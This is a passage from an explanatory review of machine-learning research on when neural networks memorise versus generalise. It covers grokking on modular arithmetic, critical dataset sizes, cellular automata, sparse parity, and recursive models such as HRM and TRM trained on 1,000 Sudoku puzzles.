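so doubling the network slightly more than halves the time. Memorisation speeds up far more when capacity is tight. By the fitted formula, going from 114,000 to 228,000 parameters at *p* = 113 makes it about 15 times faster. Small networks therefore generalise faster than they memorise, and the order can reverse as they grow. This produces three regimes:

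- **Underfitting.** The smallest networks can't represent either solution and do badly on both the training and the test equations.
- **Immediate generalisation.** Larger networks find the rule before they could have memorised the training set, so training and test accuracy rise together.
- **Memorising first.** Beyond the size at which the two times cross, networks fit the training equations first and generalise later.

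Immediate generalisation begins in networks too small to memorise. In the earlier version of the paper, the smallest networks to do well on both the training and test sets at *p* = 113 had slightly fewer than 20,000 parameters, too few to store the training labels even at 2.16 bits per parameter. They can fit the training set only by finding a more compact solution than a list of answers.

More surprisingly, this regime continues in networks with more than enough capacity to store the labels. The network with 114,000 parameters could store them twice over, but it needs more than 10,000 epochs to memorise random labels and, according to the fitted curve, only about 230 to learn division. Gradient descent learns the rule long before it could memorise every answer, so the spare capacity remains unused. At *p* = 113, the fitted curves for memorising random labels and learning division cross at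 roughly 240,000 parameters, more than four times the number needed to store the labels.

Morris and colleagues had linked generalisation more directly to limited capacity. When they trained networks on real text, test loss began to improve only once the dataset exceeded the network's capacity. They mention the theory that a network which can no longer store examples individually has to share information between them. A shortage of capacity may well encourage generalisation, but Song and Ye's results show that networks can generalise without one, at least on modular division.

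### How well the crossing predicts memorising first

Song and Ye tested the idea on the ten primes from 97 to 139. For each, they looked for the smallest network that, in all ten runs, reached 99% accuracy on the training equations before it reached 98% on the test equations. The size at which the two times cross put the primes in almost the same order as this onset size did (a rank correlation of 0.988), and it predicted the onset better than the capacity threshold did.

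The actual onset typically came at a size about 32% below the crossing. At that size, memorising random labels still takes longer than generalising, so a network can be ahead on the training equations without having memorised all of them. The criterion for onset is also much weaker than the usual one for grokking, because a one-epoch delay is enough. In one run at *p* = 113, a network with about 550,000 parameters reached 99% accuracy on the training set at epoch 55 and on the test set at epoch 95. By contrast, Power and colleagues' network took about a hundred times as long to begin generalising as to fit its training set.

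Song and Ye acknowledge several limits. The generalisation time and the delay come from the same training histories, so the agreement between the two doesn't come from an independent forecast. They have to measure the generalisation time because they can't derive it, so a new task or design needs new measurements. They also didn't vary the number of attention heads or the amount of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training).

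Their tests under other conditions are often inconclusive. When they varied the number of layers, they could locate both the crossing and the onset in only 2 of 25 cases. Without weight decay, they could locate both for two of six primes. Results for modular addition and multiplication were better. The crossing ranked five primes perfectly for addition and nearly perfectly for multiplication, but it added no detectable information beyond the prime itself.

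### Tables too large to memorise first

The fitted curves also predict that beyond a prime of about 168, no network of any size should consistently memorise before it generalises. A larger prime means more equations, which slows memorisation, so the crossing moves to larger networks. But as the network grows and *f* approaches zero, the fitted memorisation time approaches a fixed minimum while the generalisation time keeps falling, so for a large enough table, generalisation is faster at every network size.

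The figure of 168 (95% interval 149 to 193) comes from a second fit, *T*<sub>mem</sub> ≈ 2.94 *e*<sup>15.5*f*</sup>. This fit puts the last crossing at about 1.8 million parameters, where both times are about nine epochs. That prediction is an extrapolation, because the data would fill 7% of such a network's capacity and the fit uses only cases in which they would fill at least 22%.

Experiments support the trend but not an exact limit. For the primes 173, 181 and 191, Song and Ye found network sizes at which all ten runs memorised before generalising. They found no such size among those they tried for 193, 197 and 199. For 197, they tested 18 sizes from 110,000 to 10 million parameters, and at every size at least one run generalised without a delay. Simply extending the trend from smaller primes would have predicted that all runs would memorise first from about 810,000 parameters.

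Reducing the training set at 197 from 50% of the table to 40% brought back consistent delays at about 760,000 parameters, and reducing it to 25% brought them back at about 107,000. This fits the explanation, since a smaller training set takes less time to memorise. However, at one further size with half the table, eight of ten runs had delays of one or two epochs. The prediction is therefore about how consistent the delays are between runs, since some networks still memorise first.

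### Small networks that learned sums but not facts

*Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) found a similar effect of size in a simpler experiment. Transformers were trained on additions and subtractions of the digits 0 to 9, with four expressions withheld: 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. The smallest network, with 1,460 parameters, answered each withheld expression correctly in all ten attempts. Networks with 5,260, 19,940 and 10.6 million parameters answered every training expression correctly but failed all 40 attempts at the withheld ones.

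The order was reversed on 50 sentences about capital cities, where no rule would help. The smallest design scored 8.2% and the three larger ones scored 100%. When Barron and White trained networks on sums and capitals together, none solved the withheld sums. The smallest also did badly on everything else, with 31% on addition, 39% on subtraction and 2% on capitals. These patterns remained when all networks had the same weight decay and no dropout.

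The experiment is too small to establish a general trade-off between memorising and generalising. It withheld only four expressions from training. The checks run during training included those expressions, and each published score is the best of many such checks. Larger networks were scored the same way but still got zero. The smallest network also failed on numbers up to 19, scoring 0% on addition and 4.75% on subtraction. Barron and White therefore describe its success as narrow extrapolation within the digits it trained on.

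It is also unclear whether the smallest network had too little capacity to memorise the sums. The 196 training expressions have 28 possible answers, so storing the answers takes about 940 bits. The network could hold about 1,150 bits at 0.785 bits per parameter, which is barely enough, but at 3.5 bits per parameter it could hold more than five times what it needed.

Unlike Song and Ye's networks, the larger networks never moved on from memorising. After 1.5 million updates, the largest still got none of the withheld sums right. With so few examples, storing the answers may require smaller weights than applying the rule, in which case longer training wouldn't help.

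### Room for 1,000 Sudokus

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how large a network must be to memorise the 1,000 training puzzles of Sudoku-Extreme. There are about 6.67 × 10<sup>21</sup> completed Sudoku grids, so specifying one takes at most 72.5 bits, and 1,000 solutions take at most 72,500. At 0.785 bits per parameter, that requires about 92,000 parameters.

This assumes an efficient code that assigns numbers only to valid grids. A network that has not learned the rules of Sudoku would have to store each cell separately, at log<sub>2</sub> 9 or 3.17 bits. A full grid then takes 257 bits, and 1,000 grids require about 327,000 parameters. The actual number would be somewhat lower, because the puzzle already contains some of the digits.

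These are order-of-magnitude estimates for the base puzzles, without transformed copies. They use a constant from ordinary transformers trained on modular arithmetic, and a recursive network may store more or less. But the recursive networks trained on these puzzles have millions of parameters, so they very probably have room for all 1,000 solutions. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that a network with fewer layers did better on Sudoku, but even that network was far above these thresholds, so it is unlikely to have done better because it lacked room to memorise. Whether such a network memorises first also depends on how quickly it can learn to solve Sudokus, and Song and Ye measured their two times only on modular arithmetic.

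## How many examples are needed, and do more always help?

A network trained on too few examples memorises them and never learns the rule. The critical dataset size is the smallest training set from which a given network generalises within a given training budget. Such a threshold should exist if memorising a short list takes smaller weights than following the rule. But the critical size is not necessarily the size that leads to generalisation in the fewest updates or gives the highest accuracy, and on some tasks these sizes are far apart.

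### Where the threshold lies

Nanda and colleagues varied the share of the addition table modulo 113 that their one-layer transformer trained on:

| Share of the table | Number of equations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or 20% | about 1,300 or 2,600 | no generalisation within 40,000 epochs |
| 30% to 50% | about 3,800 to 6,400 | grokking, sooner with more equations |
| 60% or more | about 7,700 or more | immediate generalisation |

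On addition modulo 401, the same design failed with 5% and 10% of the table and generalised immediately with 20%. The failed 10% was about 16,000 equations, more than the entire table for modulus 113, so the threshold is neither a fixed number of equations nor a fixed share of the table. On ordinary addition of five-digit numbers, where the network receives the digits separately, the network grokked with only 700 of the ten billion possible sums.

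Networks trained on arithmetic modulo 53 never generalised from 30% of the table (about 840 equations) at the usual weight decay, but they did when weight decay was five times stronger. This seems to conflict with the prediction that weight decay doesn't move the threshold. But a measured threshold always depends on how long the networks are trained, and stronger weight decay shortens the delay before generalisation, so the original runs may have been too short.

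Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, measured how long a one-layer transformer takes to generalise on either side of the threshold. With 1,000 or 1,500 additions modulo 113, it stayed below 50% test accuracy. With about 2,000, it generalised after roughly 3,500 updates. With more, it needed about 500 updates, roughly as many as it took to fit the training set.

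Other measurements on modular addition put the threshold higher. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports no grokking with 25% or less of the table for addition or subtraction. It describes generalisation below that point as impossible, but Zhu and colleagues observed it with about 16%. The threshold also depends on the size of the network. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), transformers with vectors of 64 numbers needed about 3,000 additions modulo 113, and those with vectors of 32 needed about 4,000.

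Zhu and colleagues found the opposite on film reviews, where larger networks needed more data. But they had multiplied the starting weights by ten to produce grokking, and no exact rule determines whether a review is positive, so the result on modular addition is the better guide to algorithmic puzzles.

These thresholds also vary by chance, so Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured how often training succeeds across different random seeds. The network was a transformer with 11,856 parameters, and one task was to compute (*a* × *b* + *c* × *d*) modulo 10, with each input between 0 and 9, which gives 10,000 possible examples. When trained on 2,000 of them, 4 of 10 runs reached at least 70% accuracy on unseen examples, and with 3,000 all 10 did.

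When Ootani changed the modulus to 8, all ten runs succeeded with 2,000 examples. Changing the formula to (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*) made little difference. The number of possible answers therefore seems to matter more than the formula, at least when the inputs stay the same. There are exceptions, such as *a* × *b* + *c*, where training on 30% of the possible examples succeeded in every run modulo 6 and in none modulo 5.

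Ootani also changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how the results are rounded. This reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds without detectably changing the overall success rate. A threshold based on one run per dataset size can therefore easily be wrong. A range of sizes over which success becomes more likely is a better description than a single threshold.

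### A task on which more examples slow learning

Above the threshold, more data led to faster generalisation on modular addition, but this doesn't hold for every task. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026), small transformers needed the fewest updates to learn one kind of puzzle when the dataset was of intermediate size.

The puzzle is based on the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm from biology, which measures how well two DNA sequences match, allowing for letters that differ or are missing. It fills in a matrix with one sequence down the side and the other along the top. Each entry depends on the entries directly above, directly to the left, and diagonally above and to the left.

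$$\text{entry} = \max(\text{diagonal} + s,\; \text{above} - 5,\; \text{left} - 5)$$

Here *s* is 5 if the letters for that row and column are the same and −4 if they differ. Skipping a letter costs 5, so the first row and column count down in fives. For the short sequences AC and AG, the matrix is:

| | | A | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| **A** | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| **C** | −10 | 0 | 1 |

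The last entry is the largest of 5 − 4, 0 − 5 and 0 − 5, which is 1. In the main experiments each sequence had five letters, so the network received ten letters and had to produce all 36 numbers of a 6×6 matrix. The training sets contained between 200 and 100,000 of the 1,048,576 possible pairs of sequences.

So and colleagues measured the crossing time, the first update at which exact-match accuracy reaches a threshold τ:

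$$I(\tau; N) = \min\{t : A(t; N) \ge \tau\}$$

Here *A*(*t*; *N*) is the accuracy after *t* updates with *N* training examples, recorded separately for training examples and unseen ones. The main threshold was 98%, which meant at least 79 correct matrices out of 80. Training ended after 50,000 updates.

The networks reached 98% accuracy on unseen matrices soonest with intermediate-sized datasets. With small datasets they reached it late or never, and with the largest they needed more updates than with intermediate ones. On three-digit multiplication, by contrast, the number of updates needed levelled off or kept falling as the dataset grew.

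Training on larger datasets took more updates but fewer passes through the data. Each update used 160 examples, so one pass took 12.5 updates with 2,000 examples and 625 with 100,000. An update takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the dataset, so updates are the more useful measure if computing time is limited.

An intermediate dataset size was also best with shorter sequences, with networks of three to eight layers, with different batch sizes, and when the score was the share of correct cells, though the best size varied between these settings. The averages leave out runs that never reached the threshold, so they can make a dataset size look better than it is. Direct multiplication may also be a special case, because learning did slow down with more data on four-digit multiplication when the network had to write out the partial products first.

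### Four random bits

One possible cause is that memorising takes longer when there is more to memorise. To measure this within the same training run, So and colleagues appended four random bits to every matrix. The rule determines the matrix but not the bits, so the network can only get the bits right by memorising them for each pair of sequences.

With few examples, training accuracy rose at about the same time for the matrices and the bits, while accuracy on unseen matrices stayed low. The network was memorising both. With more examples, it fitted the matrices before the bits, even though a matrix has 36 numbers. It could do this only by using regularities that the matrices share. Accuracy on unseen matrices started to rise when training accuracy on the matrices exceeded that on the bits, and at first it rose as the difference between the two grew.

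Around the training-set size at which networks first began to generalise, adding examples reduced the number of updates needed to fit the training set. This is surprising because a network that stored every matrix separately should take longer to fit a larger set. A partly learned rule helps explain the result, since it can supply most of each matrix and leave less to memorise.

The suggested cause of the slowdown at larger sizes is that, once the network has learned most of the rule, further examples add little information about it but still contain details the network has to memorise. This is a good explanation for slow fitting of the training set, but a weaker one for slow progress on unseen matrices, where memorised details don't help.

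### Why some rules are easier to start learning

Matrices are long, so the slowdown might simply come from the length of the output. So and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, in which they could change the rule and keep the length the same. The network received a circle of 20 cells, each 0 or 1, and had to produce the next eight states of the circle. They compared three rules:

- **Rule 110.** A cell becomes 1 if it or its right neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both neighbours are all 1. Networks learned this in fewer updates as the dataset grew, and then the number levelled off.
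- **Rule 90.** A cell becomes 1 if its left and right neighbours differ. With small datasets, networks fitted the training examples long before they generalised. With large ones, they did both at nearly the same time, but took longer and longer as the dataset grew.
- **Rule 150.** A cell becomes 1 if an odd number of 1s occur among the cell and its neighbours, as in Gray's experiment. Networks could fit small training sets but rarely generalised. With enough data, they could not even fit the training set within the budget.

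Output length alone therefore can't explain the differences. So and colleagues propose that the rules differ in how much a network can predict before it knows the whole rule. They define the *k*-order signal as the largest reduction in uncertainty about a cell's next value that is possible from at most *k* of the three cells that determine it:

$$G_k = \log_2 |\mathcal{Y}| - \min_{|U| \le k} H(Y \mid X_U)$$

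*Y* is the next value and |𝒴| is the number of values it can take, here two, so the first term is 1 bit. *U* is a set of at most *k* cells, and *H*(*Y* | *X<sub>U</sub>*) is the uncertainty about *Y*, in bits, that remains when the values of those cells are known.

Under Rule 110, five of the eight possible three-cell patterns lead to 1. Always predicting 1 is therefore right 62.5% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is

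$$-\tfrac{5}{8}\log_2\tfrac{5}{8} - \tfrac{3}{8}\log_2\tfrac{3}{8} \approx 0.954$$

so *G*<sub>0</sub> is about 0.046 bits. The current value of the cell helps a little more. If it is 1, the next value is 1 in three of four patterns. If it is 0, the chances are even. The average uncertainty is then 0.906 bits, so *G*<sub>1</sub> is 0.094. With the cell and its right neighbour both known, the next value is certain unless both are 1, which is a quarter of the cases. That leaves 0.25 bits, so *G*<sub>2</sub> is 0.75.

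Under Rule 90, no single cell gives any information about the answer, but the two neighbours together determine it. Under Rule 150, the two possible answers are still equally likely when any two cells are known.

| Rule | *G*<sub>0</sub> | *G*<sub>1</sub> | *G*<sub>2</sub> | *G*<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.046 | 0.094 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

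Rule 110 was easier to learn than Rule 90, even though knowing two cells reveals more about the output under Rule 90. The small signals available from one cell, or without looking at any cells, seem to matter more because they let a network lower its loss right away with a crude prediction. The network can then build more complicated features on the simple ones.

### Accidental patterns in small samples

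If the starting rows are random, no single cell helps predict a cell in the next row under Rule 90. A finite training set still contains some single-cell patterns by chance. The share of rows in which a particular cell becomes 1 typically differs from one half by about five percentage points in 100 random rows, and by about half a point in 10,000. These patterns don't hold for new rows, but they may help a network start learning. They weaken as the dataset grows, which would explain why Rule 90 takes longer to learn from more data.

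So and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first trained networks on rows that all started with 13 to 15 ones, but still tested them on ordinary random rows. In a row with 14 ones, a cell whose left neighbour is 1 becomes 0 with probability 13/19 (68%), because 13 of the other 19 cells are also 1. A single neighbour therefore helps predict the result, although the rule is unchanged. With larger datasets, networks trained on these biased rows reached 98% on the random rows in far fewer updates than networks trained on random rows.

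The other test removed the accidental patterns. Flipping every cell in a row doesn't change which neighbours differ, so both rows have the same next state under Rule 90. A balanced training set of 2,000 examples paired each starting row with its flipped version, so that no single cell predicted anything about the next state. The comparison set had the same next states with the same frequencies, but its starting rows were chosen at random from all the rows that produce those states. On average, networks needed more updates to fit the balanced set.

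Both results support the explanation, but neither isolates the signals. The biased and balanced sets also differ from random ones in other ways, such as how similar their starting rows are. The balanced comparison measured how quickly networks fitted their training examples, not how quickly they generalised. So and colleagues have not measured comparable signals in the Needleman-Wunsch matrices, and they can't yet predict which tasks will have an intermediate optimum or where it will be.

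### Repeating examples instead of adding new ones

An earlier experiment found a similar benefit from small datasets with a much larger amount of training. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained transformers with 35 million parameters to multiply two numbers of up to a million modulo 67. Every run used 600 million training examples, counting repeats, but the number of distinct examples varied:

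| Distinct examples | Average accuracy | Runs that reached 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The networks overfitted when trained on 10 million examples or fewer, and never did better than always answering 0 when given unlimited fresh examples. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, counting repeats, 5 of 19 runs with 100 million distinct examples reached 99%, so networks can learn from that dataset, but slowly. The networks with unlimited data still learned nothing.

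Their experiments on the greatest common divisor of two numbers show more clearly that the dataset size with the fastest early progress need not give the best accuracy later. The score was the number of divisors from 1 to 100 that a network predicted correctly. After 30 million training examples, networks with 1 million or 5 million distinct examples scored 20, while those with larger datasets scored 13. The networks with 1 million distinct examples levelled off at 21 and those with 5 million at about 38, but those with 25 million reached 62 after a billion training examples. Networks with unlimited data had reached 27 by then. The best dataset size therefore increased with the length of training.

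Charton and Kempe combined repeated and fresh examples, drawing a quarter of the training examples from a fixed random set of 50,000 and generating the rest fresh. Over 600 million training examples, each fixed one appeared about 3,000 times. The network got 67 divisors right on average, compared with 25 when trained on fresh examples alone. Choosing the fixed examples more carefully made little or no difference, but mixing them with fresh ones in the same batch was essential.

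### Growth of the layers

*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the benefit of small datasets to accidental imbalances, but proposes a different mechanism. One of its tasks is sparse parity, where the input is 20 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of six of them. The network has to learn which six.

A simple two-layer network was trained by gradient descent, using the entire training set at every update. Training took about 1,500 updates with 16,384 examples and more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each update on the full set also processed 64 times as many examples, so using the small set reduced total computation about a hundredfold. Both runs used each training example once per update, so in this case the benefit can't come from more frequent repetition or from random variation between batches.

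To explain it, they analyse a network with a single hidden unit:

$$f(x) = \frac{a}{2}(w \cdot x)^2 - 1$$

The input weights *w* have to learn which inputs matter. The output weight *a* starts close to zero, and the gradient for *w* is proportional to *a*, so *w* barely changes until *a* grows. The gradient for *a* is an average over the training set. When the target is the product of two out of *d* inputs, this average is about 1/*d* over all possible examples. In a random sample of *N* examples, chance adds a term of about 1/√*N*, which is larger than 1/*d* if *N* is below *d*². The output weight then grows faster, so *w* can start learning sooner.

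Liu and colleagues prove that if training starts on *N* random examples, with *N* between *d* and *d*², and then switches to all possible inputs, the total number of updates is at most proportional to (*Nd*)<sup>1/4</sup>, apart from logarithmic factors. This bound roughly doubles when the starting set is 16 times larger.

If this is right, the labels in the small dataset shouldn't need to be correct. Liu and colleagues trained a network on a small set with random labels, then on a large set with the true ones. It learned the real task considerably faster than a network trained on the large set from the start. Training on random labels first also helped a transformer learn modular addition faster. At least part of the benefit must therefore come from changes to the weights that make later learning easier.

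The same researchers tested whether imbalances in the inputs explain the effect. They built small training sets for sparse parity in which no single input was related to the answer, as So and colleagues had done for Rule 90. Networks learned from these sets as fast as before. They then gave fresh examples the imbalances found in small random samples. This helped somewhat, but matching the small dataset would have required imbalances as strong as those in a sample of only 32 examples.

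These results and the slower fitting of the balanced set for Rule 90 can both be true despite seeming to conflict, because the tasks and networks differ, and one comparison measured training accuracy while the other measured performance on the task. But the biased rows that sped up Rule 90 are much less balanced than any realistic sample. One neighbour predicted the next value about 70% of the time, whereas in a few thousand random rows it would do so only slightly more than half the time. The experiment therefore shows that strong imbalances help, but not that the weak ones in an ordinary training set are enough. For those weak imbalances, the growth of the layers is a better-supported explanation. Lampinen, D'Angelo and colleagues give another possible reason in *The emergence of sparse attention*: transformers take longer to learn to attend to only a few positions when the data are more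 diverse, and repetition can speed this up.

If small datasets help by changing the relative size of the layers, other ways of changing it should work too. On sparse parity, Liu and colleagues closed the gap between small and large datasets by rescaling each layer's starting weights. In transformers, they narrowed the gap by using larger starting weights or a higher learning rate for the part that computes the attention proportions. Training on the small dataset was less sensitive to these choices. A common technique that fixes the scale of the attention computation almost closed the gap on sparse parity but slowed learning on modular addition, so the right adjustment depends on the task.

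## What happens when small networks learn Sudoku from 1,000 puzzles?

Some small networks trained on 1,000 Sudokus learn to solve most new puzzles, while others solve every training puzzle but few new ones. Those that generalise do so from a tiny fraction of all possible Sudokus, whereas a few thousand equations make up a large part of a modular addition table. They also do so even though a hard Sudoku takes a long series of steps, many of which depend on earlier ones.

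### The Sudoku-Extreme protocol

Wang and colleagues introduced this test in 2025 with their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). They collected about 4.25 million puzzles, a little over a quarter from easy collections and the rest from collections that Sudoku players consider exceptionally hard. They measured difficulty by how often a solver program has to guess, because having few given digits doesn't make a puzzle hard. A Sudoku needs at least 17 givens to have a unique solution, and puzzles with exactly 17 often have quite direct solutions because the givens can hardly overlap in what they reveal.

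Sudoku-Extreme uses only 1,000 of the 3,831,994 puzzles available for training, but all 422,786 test puzzles. That is more than 400 test puzzles for each puzzle used for training.

Each of the 1,000 base puzzles comes with 1,000 transformed copies, made by relabelling the digits or rearranging rows, columns and whole bands of three in ways that keep the Sudoku valid. This gives a million training examples but only 1,000 essentially different puzzles. The network receives 81 tokens, each a digit or a blank, and is trained to output the finished grid. The training data includes none of the deductions that lead to it. The score is exact-match accuracy, so every cell has to be right.

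Each epoch in this protocol uses one copy of each of the 1,000 base puzzles, so a run of 60,000 epochs with batches of 768 puzzles makes 78,125 updates.

### How the Tiny Recursive Model works

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a simplified version of HRM. It works with three arrays, each of which holds a vector of 512 numbers for every cell:

- *x* is the question. It encodes the puzzle and stays the same throughout.
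- *y* is the current answer. An output layer can turn it into a complete grid of digits at any point.
- *z* is the latent state, a kind of scratchpad that doesn't directly correspond to a grid.

A single network *f* with two layers updates both *z* and *y*. It first updates the scratchpad six times, then uses the result to update the answer once:

$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z) \quad \text{(six times)}$$

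$$y \leftarrow f(y + z) \quad \text{(once)}$$

The same weights can do both jobs because the network includes the question *x* in its summed input only when it updates *z*.

These seven calls to the network form one cycle, and three cycles form a segment. At the end of each segment, the training program reads the answer from *y*, computes the loss for all cells and updates the weights. The next segment starts from the final values of *y* and *z* in the previous one. In this method, called deep supervision, a puzzle can go through up to 16 segments.

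Only the last of the three cycles contributes to the gradient. Computing a gradient requires storing the intermediate results of every step it covers, so including all three cycles would take far more memory. The first two cycles still improve *y* and *z* because they use the same weights as the third, and deep supervision trains those weights to improve whatever state a segment starts from. No gradient passes from one segment back to the previous one either.

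The network also learns when to stop. A second output estimates the probability that the whole grid is correct, and once this exceeds one half, training moves on to a new puzzle. Without this, every puzzle would take 16 updates, even those the network had already solved. HRM has a similar mechanism and used fewer than two segments per Sudoku on average during training. At test time, both networks always run all 16 segments.

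Each segment calls a two-layer network 21 times, so a puzzle passes through 42 layers per segment and 672 in total. The Sudoku version has only 5 million parameters because it reuses the same two layers every time.

### How HRM differs

HRM uses a separate network for each of its two states. Each network has four layers, and together they have 27 million parameters. Wang and colleagues describe them as a fast, low-level module and a slow, high-level one, by analogy with the brain. In TRM's terms, the low-level network updates *z* and the high-level network updates *y*. In each segment, the low-level network runs twice and the high-level one runs once, and this sequence repeats once, for six calls in total. The gradient covers only the last call to each network.

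Wang and colleagues justify this short gradient with a fixed-point argument. Suppose that repeated updates have brought the state to a value *z*\* that another update would leave unchanged, so *z*\* = *F*(*z*\*, θ), where θ stands for the weights. If *J* is the rate at which the output of *F* changes with *z*, the implicit function theorem gives the exact gradient of the final state:

$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} = (I + J + J^2 + \dots)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

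HRM keeps only the first term of the series, *I*, which corresponds to the final update. For example, if *z* is a single number and *F*(*z*, θ) = 0.5*z* + θ, the fixed point is 2θ, so the exact gradient is 2. The first term alone gives 1, which has the right sign but is half the size.

Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that HRM probably hasn't reached a fixed point when it uses this formula, since it has made only four calls by then. Wang and colleagues give an example with many more calls in which the state was still changing. TRM doesn't need to assume a fixed point, because it computes the gradient through a complete cycle.

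### From 0% to 87% on the same puzzles

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer that had to produce the whole grid in one pass. The table gives the published scores after training on the 1,000 puzzles.

| Network | Parameters | Layers applied to a test puzzle | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass transformer | 27 million | 8 | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 384 | 55.0% |
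| TRM | 5 million | 672 | 87.4% |

TRM solved about 370 new puzzles for every base puzzle in its training set. No test puzzle is a transformed copy of a training puzzle, so memorised training solutions can't explain this result. The version that solved 87.4% of the test puzzles combines information from different cells using fixed, learned weights. A version with ordinary attention and 7 million parameters solved 74.7%.

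The published HRM and TRM scores come from single runs. Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, trained TRM three times with the original code and settings. The runs averaged 83.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. TRM's advantage over HRM is much larger than this variation.

The one-pass transformer may have scored zero because its eight layers can't carry out enough steps to solve the puzzles, rather than because it memorised them. When Wang and colleagues trained the same design on all 3.8 million puzzles, it still solved only 16.9%, mostly easy ones. On that larger set, making a transformer deeper helped but making it wider didn't, and HRM came close to a perfect score. The contrast between the one-pass transformer and HRM therefore reflects differences in both how much computation a network can do and how well it generalises from few examples.

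### Every training puzzle solved, but few new ones

*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (Sapunov, 2026) reports a clearer case of memorisation. A Universal Transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly, so like HRM and TRM it can do a lot of computation with few weights. Sapunov's version had 3.2 million parameters and ran its block up to 18 times. It also had memory vectors that didn't belong to any cell, which the network could read and change at every step.

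Trained on all 3.8 million puzzles, this network solved about 57% of new ones. On one puzzle with 23 given digits, the number of correct cells rose from 31 after the first step to 53, 60, 74 and finally all 81. Without memory vectors, the same design solved only 2.5% of new puzzles. Many early runs failed because the network learned to stop after too few steps. Sapunov fixed this by changing the starting settings so that training began with all 18 steps.

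Sapunov then trained the network on 1,000 base puzzles with 1,000 copies each, as in the TRM protocol:

| Settings | Training puzzles solved | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.01, no penalty for extra steps | 100% | 8.1% |
| Weight decay 0.1, penalty for extra steps | 99.6% | 6.0% |

Unlike the one-pass transformer, this design can solve more than half of the test puzzles if it has enough training data. It can therefore do the computation, and it fails after training on 1,000 puzzles because it does not generalise from them.

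The network did more than memorise a list of training answers, because it also solved about one in twelve new puzzles. It also had too little capacity to store a million transformed copies separately. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the figure Morris and colleagues report for GPT-2-style networks, it could hold about 11.5 million bits. Sapunov describes the puzzles as having at most 24 givens, which leaves at least 57 blank cells. Storing those cells one by one for a million puzzles would take about 180 million bits. If the 100% applies to the copies as well as the base puzzles, the network must have used something the copies share, which could be the structure of their base puzzle, some of Sudoku's rules, or both.

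### Why TRM generalised and this network didn't

Sapunov conjectures that repeatedly improving its own answer makes TRM better at learning a general procedure. TRM produces a full answer after each segment, receives a loss for it, and feeds it into the next segment. Sapunov's network makes a single pass with one loss at the end, and has no separate answer state to read and revise.

Sapunov didn't isolate this cause and points out that the two designs differ in several ways. TRM has more parameters and keeps two vectors per cell from one step to the next. Its 87.4% version doesn't use attention, so the 74.7% version is the closer comparison. Sapunov describes the second set of training settings as matching TRM's safeguards against overfitting, but Jolicoeur-Martineau used a weight decay of 1.0 on Sudoku, ten times Sapunov's value. Weight decay strongly affects generalisation on modular arithmetic,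 so this difference could matter here too.

Results from other networks partly support the conjecture. Baek and colleagues trained a looped transformer, which also applies the same layers repeatedly. It solved 61.7% of new puzzles when trained without deep supervision, and 83.6% when they added deep supervision and TRM's separate answer and latent states. Repeated answers with feedback may therefore help, but a recursive network can generalise reasonably well without them, so their absence alone can't explain a score of 8.1%.

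### Scores that depend on the training set

Several later networks have published scores above TRM's, but often with more puzzles or more computation. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, retrained three of them on the 1,000 base puzzles:

- The **Recursive Stem Model (RSM)**, from *Form Follows Function* (Hakimi, 2026), builds on the recursion of HRM and TRM. But it computes a loss only for the final step, and it increases the number of recursive steps as training goes on.
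- The **Fixed-Point Reasoner (FPRM)** applies its layers until its state almost stops changing. If the state fails to settle, it takes smaller steps.
- The **Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoner (SFPRM)** does the same but keeps every state vector at length 1, so the state can't grow without limit. It stops when the next update would turn no vector by more than about 8 degrees.

Glass and colleagues trained each network twice, for 65,104 updates. In the table, "best" is the checkpoint that did best on a sample of 10,368 test puzzles, and "final" is the network after the last update. Both columns give average accuracy on the full test set.

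| Network | Best, 1,000 puzzles | Final, 1,000 puzzles | Published score | Conditions of the published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 88.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 1,000 puzzles |
| SFPRM | 73.6% | 14.7% | 96.6% | 5,000 puzzles |
| FPRM | 71.1% | 69.5% | 94.2% | 1,000 puzzles, far more computation |
| RSM | 20.5% | 19.3% | 97.5% | 3.8 million puzzles, extra recursion on the test |

TRM, which has the lowest published score of the four, did best when all four were trained on the same puzzles. RSM solved only about a fifth of the new puzzles, despite having the highest published score. RSM and SFPRM both fitted the training set almost perfectly, so their low scores come from poor generalisation rather than a failure to learn the examples.

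The comparison shows that we can infer very little from RSM's 97.5% about how it learns from 1,000 puzzles. The same is true of Sapunov's network, whose score falls from 57% to 8% when the number of distinct puzzles drops from 3.8 million to 1,000. The comparison doesn't show that TRM would also beat RSM with millions of puzzles, although TRM would probably improve with more data, as HRM did.

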